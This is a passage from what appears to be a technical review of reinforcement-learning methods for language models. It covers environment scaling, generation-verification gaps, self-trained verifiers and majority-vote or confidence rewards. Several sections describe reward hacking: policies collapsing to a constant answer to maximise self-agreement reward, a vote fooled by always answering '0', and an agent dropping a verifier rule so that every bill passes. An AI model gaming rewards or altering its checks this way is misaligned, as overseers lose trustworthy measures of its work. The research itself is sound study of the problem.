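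RLVE describes its approach as far cheaper than DeepMath-103K, a dataset of mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build, but it does not price the labour of its own team. Divided among 400 environments, $138,000 comes to $345 each, or about three hours' work at Mercor's average rate. An expert would have to work quickly to design, write and debug an environment in that time, although adding the cost of the GPU hours to the budget would allow more time.

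EnvFactory needs much less work per environment, but people still wrote the instructions for its agents, decided what the tests should cover and designed the reward. The reward compares the policy's tool calls and the final state of the database with those of a reference solution. The team had to try five ways of weighting the two comparisons, and equal weights worked best.

Its tests also check only whether a tool does what the design specifies. If the search agent got the airlines' refund process wrong, a booking tool can pass every test and still train agents on the wrong procedure. Finding such mistakes requires checking the tool against the real service or asking someone who knows it.

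Another approach is to reuse environments that people have already built. Huang and colleagues designed EnvHarness to alter an environment from the outside while keeping its original verifier. In a simulated household where the agent must put a clean mug on a desk, EnvHarness can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the descriptions the agent receives, or add a second chore. A model analyzes the agent's attempts and selects changes that target its weaknesses. Training on these variants improved results on unseen tasks by up to 9 points over training on the original environments. People build the verifier once and can use it for many tasks, but those tasks all stay close to the original work.

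### More tasks or new rules

Whether such variants count as new environments depends on a distinction that Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, try to make precise. They define an environment as a set of rules,

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y}),$$

which covers the possible states, the actions open to the agent, how actions change the state, what the agent can observe and how it observes it, and the feedback it receives. A task is a goal within those rules, together with its constraints, starting conditions and test of success.

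Suppose an agent learns to file expense reports in one application. Reports for a train ticket, a client dinner and a hotel are three tasks. A second application that requires approval before the purchase and does not allow edits to rejected reports is a new environment, because the same actions have different consequences there. Changing only the colours or internal code would not create a new environment. Two environments count as different only if some way of acting would produce observably different results in them.

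Zhang and colleagues argue that adding tasks under fixed rules will not by itself prepare an agent for new rules. Training in one environment improves the agent's expected score there, whereas a general agent needs a high average score over all the environments it may meet. An agent can raise the first score without raising the second by relying on habits that work only under the rules it knows. This argument is correct, but the paper includes no experiment to measure how large the gap between the two scores is.

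Zhang and colleagues also concede that an agent that will always work in the same application may need only more tasks in that application. Some critics think careful human design matters more than the number of environments, or that agents will learn the quirks of synthetic environments and fail in real ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that synthetic environments can complement careful design and real data because they allow repeated, controlled changes of rules.

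The definition makes developers' counts harder to interpret. If the agent has the same commands and editor in every repository, the coding tasks that DeepSeek took from GitHub are closer to thousands of tasks in one environment, though counting each repository separately might give thousands of environments.

Most of RLVE's 400 environments also look like tasks under this definition. Whether the problem is a Sudoku or a list to sort, the policy reads one question, writes one answer and gets one score. The same is true of the four coding environments. EnvFactory comes closest to varying the rules, because its environments have different tools and databases. However, it also has the weakest evidence on how results change with the number of environments.

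### Transfer to different work

RLVE drew its 50 test environments at random from the same suite as its training environments, and some closely resemble ones used in training. For example, one test task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight. The largest training collection includes counting such trees and finding one when each link runs in only one direction. A policy that does well on the test has learnt something it can use on new puzzles, but those puzzles may be very similar to ones it has practised.

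Baxter's theorem also covers only this kind of transfer, because it assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption fails for an agent that moves from graph puzzles to insurance claims. The experiment is stricter than the theorem in one respect, since the policies got no practice on the test environments.

RLVE also trained models on all 400 environments and tested them on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. One model had stopped improving after long training on about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU hours of training in the new environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 GPU hours on its old problems. So practice on puzzles can improve performance on problems written for other purposes. But the benchmark problems are still self-contained and have checkable answers,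 and this experiment did not vary the number of environments.

EnvFactory tests agents on more practical tasks, handling customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Its training domains were commerce, finance, travel, office work, lifestyle, research and utilities. Travel matches the airline setting fairly well, as commerce does the shop, but none of the seven obviously matches telecoms. The table gives scores before and after training.

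| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 12.0 | 7.0 → 16.7 | 22.8 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0 → 36.0 | 38.6 → 42.1 | 13.2 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 → 44.0 | 43.0 → 43.9 | 21.9 → 13.2 |

Retail scores rose for all three models and airline scores rose for two, but telecoms scores fell for all three. The largest model's average over the three settings rose from 32.3 to 33.7, which hides its loss in telecoms. Poor coverage could explain that loss, but the settings also differ in difficulty and in what the customer has to do. The AWM models, trained on 526 environments, improved in telecoms and got worse in airline and retail.

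A better test would leave a whole family of tasks out of training, such as every graph problem or every kind of telecoms support, and measure performance on that family as the number of other families in training grows. None of these experiments did this. A developer who has trained an agent on hotel bookings and retail returns therefore has little basis for skipping training on telecoms.

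## Theory of what a model can learn from its own checking

Every experiment in the last section used a program to score the policy's attempts. Many types of task have no such program, and the cheapest substitute is the policy itself. It makes several attempts at a task, judges them, and trains on the ones it judged good. This loop adds no new information, so any improvement has to come from the policy being better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

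### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a definition that researchers can measure. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $J(f)$ be its average true score, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also judges each answer, and a rule turns the judgement into a weight $w(x,y)$, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Filtering the answers produces a new distribution,

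$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(x,y),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement that the filtering brings:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64 percent are right, so the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the answers is 24 points.

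Now suppose the model trains on the accepted answers until it is right 64 percent of the time. Its remaining mistakes are mostly ones that passed its own check, so assume it accepts 60 percent of wrong answers in the next round. Out of 100 new answers, it accepts 51.2 right ones and 21.6 wrong ones, so about 70 percent of the accepted answers are right. The gain has shrunk from 24 percentage points to about 6.

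The arithmetic is simpler in odds. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer before filtering and $p'$ the chance after it, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}.$$

The odds of a right answer go from 2:3 to 16:9 in the first round and to 64:27 in the second. If the model had still accepted only 30 percent of wrong answers in the second round, its accuracy would have reached about 83 percent. The second round therefore gains less than the first mostly because the model's judgement is worse, and partly because fewer mistakes are left to remove. Filtering has no effect when the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it makes the model worse when the model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

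This calculation applies to a single question, and an average over many questions can be misleading. A model might always get 40 percent of questions right and always get the other 60 percent wrong. If it accepts answers at the same rates as before, 64 percent of the accepted answers are again right. But the model learns nothing, because filtering cannot improve the results on a question when all the answers to it are equally good or bad. Song and colleagues therefore require that the model's answers to a question vary in quality, as GRPO does for a different reason.

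They also require that training reproduce the filtered distribution closely. If training misses it by at most $\varepsilon$ in average score, then

$$J(f_{\text{new}}) - J(f) \ge \text{gap}(f) - \varepsilon.$$

A model's score can also rise for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Two of the models that Song and colleagues trained improved by more than the gap predicted, because they had learnt to put their answers in the required format. A developer who compares only the scores before and after training would credit that improvement to self-checking.

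### How the gap varied with size and method

Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current models and have had no training as chat assistants. They sampled 128 answers to each question and collected one judgement per answer. One judging method used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. They also tried a yes-or-no version of the written judgement and a knockout tournament between answers.

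The table shows results for one model family, Qwen-1.5, on grade-school word problems. All figures are percentages or percentage points. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest possible gain on that question, averaged over all questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
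| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The gaps are much smaller than the 24 points in the example. The smallest model gained nothing from checking itself, which Song and colleagues attribute to a lack of basic reasoning and instruction following. One-word verdicts gave the largest gain at 7 billion parameters but a loss at 14 billion. Written scores gave smaller gains but never caused a substantial loss.

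With written scores, the relative gap tends to grow with the computation spent on pre-training, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. In the table, however, the gap dips at 7 billion parameters, and the chat versions of the Qwen models did not follow the pattern. The trend suggests that larger models judge their own work better, but it is too loose to predict how well a particular model will do.

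When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger and its mistakes became harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a small model checked a large one, which is a problem for plans to save money by having a cheap model oversee an expensive one.

Different judging methods also caught different mistakes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave 4.7 points, while accepting only answers that passed all three gave 5.5.

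The type of task mattered too. On trivia questions, the gap for the Qwen-2 models stayed below 1 point at every size. On small Sudoku puzzles, where a few lines of code can check a solution, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing from checking itself, while the 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.8 percent correct to 25.8 percent. So a model can be unable to verify solutions even when the task is easy to verify in principle.

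Song and colleagues then repeated the whole loop. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A single answer became more likely to be right, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell. On some questions the model had settled on a wrong answer and stopped producing the right one.

They traced this loss to the verifier by replacing it. The loss disappeared when they filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with true labels, but returned when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier. So a stronger verifier does not prevent the problem if it still accepts some wrong answers.

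### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such a loop stops. They track two quantities during training. The solver's uncertainty, $U_s$, measures how improbable the model finds a typical answer of its own. The verifier's uncertainty, $U_v$, measures the same thing for the answer the model selects from 16 attempts. Lower is better for both. The difference, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives learning:

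$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, while $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap pushes them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $dG/dt = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$, so the gap shrinks exponentially. The solver's uncertainty does the same:

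$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right).$$

Here $G_0$ is the initial gap. The final uncertainty $U_{s,\infty}$ corresponds to a ceiling on ability that longer training does not raise.

For example, let the solver start at 100 and the verifier at 80, let $\alpha$ be twice $\beta$, and let $b$ be zero. The solver then falls two points for every point the verifier falls, and they meet at 60. At that point the selected answers are no better than typical ones, so the model has nothing left to learn from them.

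If outside data improves the verifier from 80 to 75 at the start, the two meet at 50 instead of 60. This 5-point improvement in the verifier improves the final solver by 10 points because it widens the gap that drives both of them. The closer $\beta$ is to $\alpha$, the larger this multiplier becomes.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect by replacing some of the answers that a small model had selected with answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. The table gives accuracy on the training questions.

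| Model and questions | Before training | Self-selected answers only | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, competition maths | 30.3 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition maths | 36.0 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, grade-school maths | 73.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, grade-school maths | 63.1 | 88.7 | 87.9 |

The outside answers raised the ceiling by 1 to 3 points in competition maths and had almost no effect in grade-school maths. DeepSeek-V3 answered 91 percent of the grade-school problems correctly, and the small models had reached nearly 89 percent without it, so its answers could add little. The theory also predicts that the results depend on the amount of outside data, not on when it is added. Adding the data early, late or evenly changed the results by about 2 points at most, roughly as predicted, although for Llama in competition maths a difference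 of that size is most of the gain.

An exponential curve explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the training runs over ten epochs. This is limited support for the equations, because a curve with an adjustable start, speed and final level will match almost any measurement that falls and then levels off.

Because Sun and colleagues treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as constant, their equations predict that a model with the same verifier but a worse solver ends up better. If the verifier still starts at 80 but the solver starts at 110, the two meet at 50 instead of 60. The paper gives the effect of a larger initial gap as $-\beta/(\alpha-\beta)$ in the main text and $-\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$ in the appendix. The first is correct if the verifier's starting point stays fixed, and the second if the solver's does, which may explain the discrepancy. We should not expect damaging a model before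 training to improve the result, so the equations are safer for describing one training run than for comparing different models.

The theory also uses uncertainty as a stand-in for accuracy. In most runs, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. But with Phi-3.5-mini on competition maths, both fell after several epochs because the model became more confident in wrong answers. The selection rule makes this more likely. Among the answers that pass the model's own check, it picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability per word, and a confident mistake scores well on that measure.

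### Training the verifier with reference solutions

Both accounts attribute the limit to the verifier, so an obvious response is to train it. Training data is hard to find, though, because a known final answer shows that an attempt is wrong but not which step went wrong.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by giving the model a reference solution. A model that cannot find the flaw in an attempt unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. In their method, two copies of the same model review an attempt. One copy, the teacher, sees the reference, and the other, the student, does not. Training moves the student's verdict and written feedback towards the teacher's, and also rewards correct verdicts. Afterwards the student can review attempts at problems that have no reference.

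The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B both wrote the solutions and checked them as the verifier. The verifier either accepted a solution or explained what was wrong so that the model could revise it, for up to 20 rounds. The "hard" problems were those Qwen3-8B solved less than 20 percent of the time, and the "hardest" were those it never solved in 32 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a science benchmark.

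| Setup | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The untrained verifier hardly helped, but with the trained one, the 8-billion-parameter model beat a model about 30 times its size. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where the model solved 5.5 percent of the hardest problems and 27.4 percent of the hard ones. A model four times larger, without a verifier, solved 2.7 percent and 17.8 percent.

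Simpler kinds of training helped much less. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts brought small gains. Training it to imitate finished examples of the teacher's feedback brought none, although the examples contained the same information. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the verifier then practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. In the more effective method, the verifier writes the feedback and the teacher corrects it along the way.

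The trained verifier also improved the policy. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and trained it further, giving it the verifier's feedback between attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy, before any feedback, rose from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the hard ones. The same amount of extra RLVR without feedback did not improve accuracy.

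Most of this improvement did not require specially training the verifier. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 percent to 29.8 percent when the policy checked its own work, and to 31.2 percent with the self-trained verifier. In both cases the feedback helped the policy find right answers, but the reward it learnt from still came from comparing final answers with known ones.

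Self-trained verification needs a reference solution for each training problem, but people do not have to judge individual rollouts or write critiques. The trained verifier can then work on new problems without references. Wu and Raghunathan have not shown that the method works for code or open-ended reasoning. It also assumes that comparing an attempt with the reference reveals the mistake. This is reasonable in mathematics, but a legal brief can differ from a good example in many ways without being wrong.

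### Logic puzzles without outside labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave the model only puzzles, without the references or the known answers. Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, which means Ann told the truth and is a knight. Adding people makes the puzzle harder, and a program can always work out the true answer for comparison.

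The model answered each puzzle several times and judged each answer repeatedly. It labelled an answer right if, say, at least 60 percent of its verdicts were favourable, labelled it wrong if at least 60 percent were unfavourable, and discarded the rest. Training then made the answers labelled right more likely and those labelled wrong less likely. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, by number of people in the puzzle.

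| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own labels on 2–3 people, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own labels on 2–3 people, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own labels on 2–3, then on 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True labels on 2–3 people, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Own labels on 2–3, then true labels on 4–5 | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 | 53.3 |
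| True labels on 2–3, then on 4–5 people | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The model learned to solve small puzzles fairly well from its own training signal, but little of that skill carried over to large ones. Its accuracy on puzzles with 6 to 8 people doubled to about 20 percent, compared with nearly 30 percent when the second stage used true labels.

Each repetition of the loop brought a smaller gain, as Song and colleagues had also found. Average accuracy rose by 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The third-round gain may be due to chance, because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for labelling an answer as right and only one beat the second round. A developer without true labels would not have known which threshold to choose.

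The last two rows are more encouraging. Training on the model's own labels first and true labels second gave the same average as using true labels in both stages. Self-checking therefore replaced true labels in one of the two stages, the easy one. This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, but if it holds elsewhere, developers could save their labels for problems that the model cannot yet judge.

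Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing from its own labels. The 12-billion-parameter version, which could also revise its answers after its own feedback, reached 52.8 percent, nearly matching the 53.6 percent it reached with true labels. But self-checking had a smaller gain to match in this model, because true labels raised its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with nearly 16 for the smaller one.

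The 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers poorly. In a sample, it accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.24, compared with 2.67 in the first round of the worked example. By the odds formula, filtering at that ratio would raise accuracy on small puzzles from 62 to about 67 percent. The model reached 71 percent, perhaps because the training also used the rejected answers as examples to avoid.

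Qi and colleagues also trained the model on 20,000 reasoning questions, some of which asked for proofs or scientific explanations that no program can easily check. The model improved by 1 to 3 points on three of the four mathematics benchmarks but did not improve on grade-school problems. Because the questions had no true labels, they could not tell how much of the shortfall came from bad judgements and how much from the choice of questions.

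### Checking facts

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, as expected, because a model that does not know a country's capital has no way to work it out. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found large gaps on factual questions when they asked something slightly different.

One study trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, using ten paraphrases of each. Models could usually tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. Neither change was visible in the training loss, so a developer has to test recall and recognition separately.

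Flagship commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and 12 percent of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for the model's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 percent by the odds formula.

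Davidson and colleagues' results probably would not hold for a model that checks its own answers. They supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas a self-improving model has to reject wrong answers that it rated likely enough to produce. The correct score was also always among the proposals, but a self-improving model may never generate the correct answer. These differences could explain why Song and colleagues found so little gain, although the two groups also used different models and facts. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether filtering would improve a model's own answers.

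Their most worrying result concerns facts that change. They changed a fact that a model had already learnt and trained the model on paraphrases of the new version. The model began to give the new answer, but when asked to check answers, it accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text had stated the new fact without saying that the old one no longer applied.

Suppose a company lowers its limit for client dinners from $75 to $60. An agent trained on the new policy might quote the $60 limit correctly and still approve a $70 dinner when checking an expense report. Its judgements would then contain no information about the change, and more rounds of self-training would not correct the error. Someone would have to supply examples that mark the old limit as wrong.

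### Better search and a larger set of accepted tasks

A rising score after self-training can mean that the agent finds acceptable solutions more often, or that it can now get solutions accepted on tasks where none would have been accepted before. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these cases by defining two sets of tasks. An agent's native reach is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass the verifier with the agent's default permissions and help. The closure frontier is the larger set for which some solution would pass with any permissions and help that the current rules allow. Both definitions require only that an acceptable solution exists, even if the agent is unlikely to find it.

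For example, suppose an agent is allowed to fill in an expense form but not to attach a receipt. If the rules require a receipt for a hotel bill, the agent can never get the bill approved, however well it searches. If the rules let a manager grant permission to attach one on request, getting the bill approved is outside the agent's native reach but inside its closure frontier. Otherwise, it is outside both.

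Lu proves that an updated agent's native reach stays inside the old closure frontier if the new verifier accepts nothing the old one would have rejected, and the updated agent by default does only what the old rules could have permitted. An update must break at least one of these conditions to get beyond the old frontier. The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use the result when someone claims that an agent has expanded its own abilities, by checking whether the update broke either condition.

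He illustrates this with program repair. Each program combines eight true-or-false inputs in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one output remains. This takes seven operators, each either AND, OR or XOR. A target is a complete table of the outputs the repaired program should give, and the verifier checks every row.

The permissions determine how many targets the agent can reach. It can write $3^4 = 81$ different programs if it may edit only the four operators next to the inputs, and $3^7 = 2{,}187$ if it may edit all seven. Each program computes a different table, so these are also the numbers of reachable targets.

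How fast a search finds a program that passes depends on the feedback it receives. A blind search submits one program after another, while a guided search receives an input on which the rejected program failed and skips every later candidate that fails on the same input. The table gives the average number of verifier calls before a program passed.

| Operators the agent may edit | Reachable targets | Calls, blind search | Calls, guided search |
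|---|---|---|---|
| The four next to the inputs | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With full permissions, feedback cut the number of calls by 99 percent but added no targets. Computation fell by less, because the guided search still has to examine the candidates it skips. The wider permissions added 2,106 targets and made each search longer.

One of the added targets is a program that no search could reach under the old permissions, which fixed the final operator as AND. The program should output "true" if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are. It should therefore output "true" when the first four are true and the last four are false. But AND, OR and XOR all give "false" when both their inputs are false, so in this case the second half of the program outputs "false" whatever operators it contains, and the final AND gives "false" too.

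Most of the gains in this section are improvements in search. When Wu and Raghunathan's model went from 1.5 to 21 percent on hard science problems, it was finding answers that the same check would have accepted from the start. Such gains can be very valuable, as the drop from 1,094 calls to about 10 suggests. But however good a model trained on problems with single-integer answers becomes, it will not get credit for a proof until someone provides a verifier that can accept proofs.

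Lu's results assume that the verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong solution. This holds in his experiment because the verifier checks all 256 possible inputs. He also allows for a verifier that makes random mistakes, provided it judges each solution correctly at least two-thirds of the time. Taking the majority of enough independent checks then makes errors as rare as desired without changing which tasks count as accepted. A language model that judges its own work meets neither requirement, because it will accept some mistakes nearly every time and its repeated judgements are not independent.

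If the verifier is not required to be sound, an agent that can modify it can easily appear to solve more tasks. For example, it can drop the rule about receipts so that every hotel bill passes.

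## Experiments that reward agreement instead of correctness

A model can produce a training signal without judging its own answers. It answers the same question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. This needs no human labels, and early on it can work almost as well as training on the true answers, but accuracy often collapses in longer runs.

### How a majority vote becomes a reward

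*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models this way on the questions from several benchmarks, without using the answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one as the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the solutions. When the question comes up again, the program computes a new label from the updated policy's solutions.

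The program has to determine whether two answers are the same. Integers are easy to compare, but two correct bug fixes may share almost no code. Most of the experiments therefore use mathematics problems with short answers.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, and the policy writes 16 solutions.

| Final answer | Solutions | Reward from the vote | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
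| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers, none given more than twice | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The most common answer is 18, so the label is wrong. But 12 of the 16 rewards are right, because most of the wrong answers don't match the label and so correctly earn no reward. Zuo and colleagues measured the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 questions. At the start, only 37 percent of the labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6 percent of the total.

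The 92 percent is only about 5 points better than giving every solution a 0, which would have been right about 87 percent of the time because the untrained model solved 12.9 percent of the problems. The model would have learned nothing from those rewards. In the example, all three positive rewards go to wrong solutions, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +2.08 and gives the one correct solution −0.48. With gold reward, the correct solution would get +3.87.

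### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward the policy for being confident. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, score the confidence of a solution as

$$C = -\frac{1}{|T|\,k}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j),$$

where $T$ is a set of positions in the text, usually near the final answer, and $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. The score is high when one token dominates. With $k = 2$, two tokens at 50 percent each score 0.69, while tokens at 99 and 1 percent score 2.31. Yang, Xia and colleagues use the score to weight votes. Other researchers use a related measure, self-certainty, directly as the reward, which removes the need to compare final answers.

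In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy could fool a vote by answering "0" to every problem. Their reward instead depends on whether, after each reasoning step, the model already assigns a higher probability to the solution's own final answer than to the answers from other attempts, which tends to happen earlier in correct solutions. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2 percent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, compared with 51.8 percent for GRPO with gold reward. The method does not fully close the loophole. If every attempt ends in "0", there are no other answers to compare and the consistency score is perfect, so the method adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

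### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues report that training on majority-vote answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6 to 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500. After training, a single answer from the Qwen model was correct more often than a majority vote over 64 of its answers had been before training, so the model had learned more than to repeat its original majority answers. Gains were smaller on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

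Zuo and colleagues found that training on answers chosen by voting worked nearly as well on MATH-500 as training on the true answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two methods for Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 33.1 | 59.1 |
| Majority vote | 22.1 | 52.3 | 80.4 |
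| True answers | 62.7 | 82.6 | 90.8 |

On MATH-500, voting achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training on the true answers, but on AIME it achieved only about a quarter. This comparison somewhat understates how well voting works, because a model that trains on the true answers to its own test can memorise them.

A large gain by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the vote taught the model anything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that even random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for gold reward. One possible reason is that the model saw the benchmark during pre-training. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest for more than half of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for about 4 percent.

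### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of problems and tested it on separate exams. Training on two of the sets produced best results that matched those from gold reward. Training on the third, the 17,398 competition problems of the DAPO dataset, at first raised accuracy as fast as gold reward did. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the level gold reward eventually reached, and then fell sharply.

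By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, and its reward had risen sharply. A policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar collapse outside mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by vote on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged towards a single output. Only models with extra mathematical pre-training gained from voting, and rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

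*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, all eventually failed on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 updates while the average reward kept rising, so a developer without the true answers would have seen only the rising reward.

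Very small training sets are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME questions alone, the model's attempts at nearly every question came to agree, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stops once all attempts at a question agree, because the rewards no longer vary. A large set keeps supplying new questions, which favours a shortcut that works on all of them.

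### Why the batch matters

These failures do not explain why training works at first, even when most labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the explanation lies in the batch, the group of questions that the algorithm uses for one update. The algorithm adds up the gradients from all the questions before it changes the weights. For $B$ questions with $n$ solutions each, the update is

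$$G(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r), \qquad g_i(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of solution $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$.

In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. It does harm mainly when wrong labels on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

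For Qwen3-4B-Base, the voted answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions in the first batch. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the update still raised the expected gold reward on 82 percent of those questions.

They split the update from the vote into two parts:

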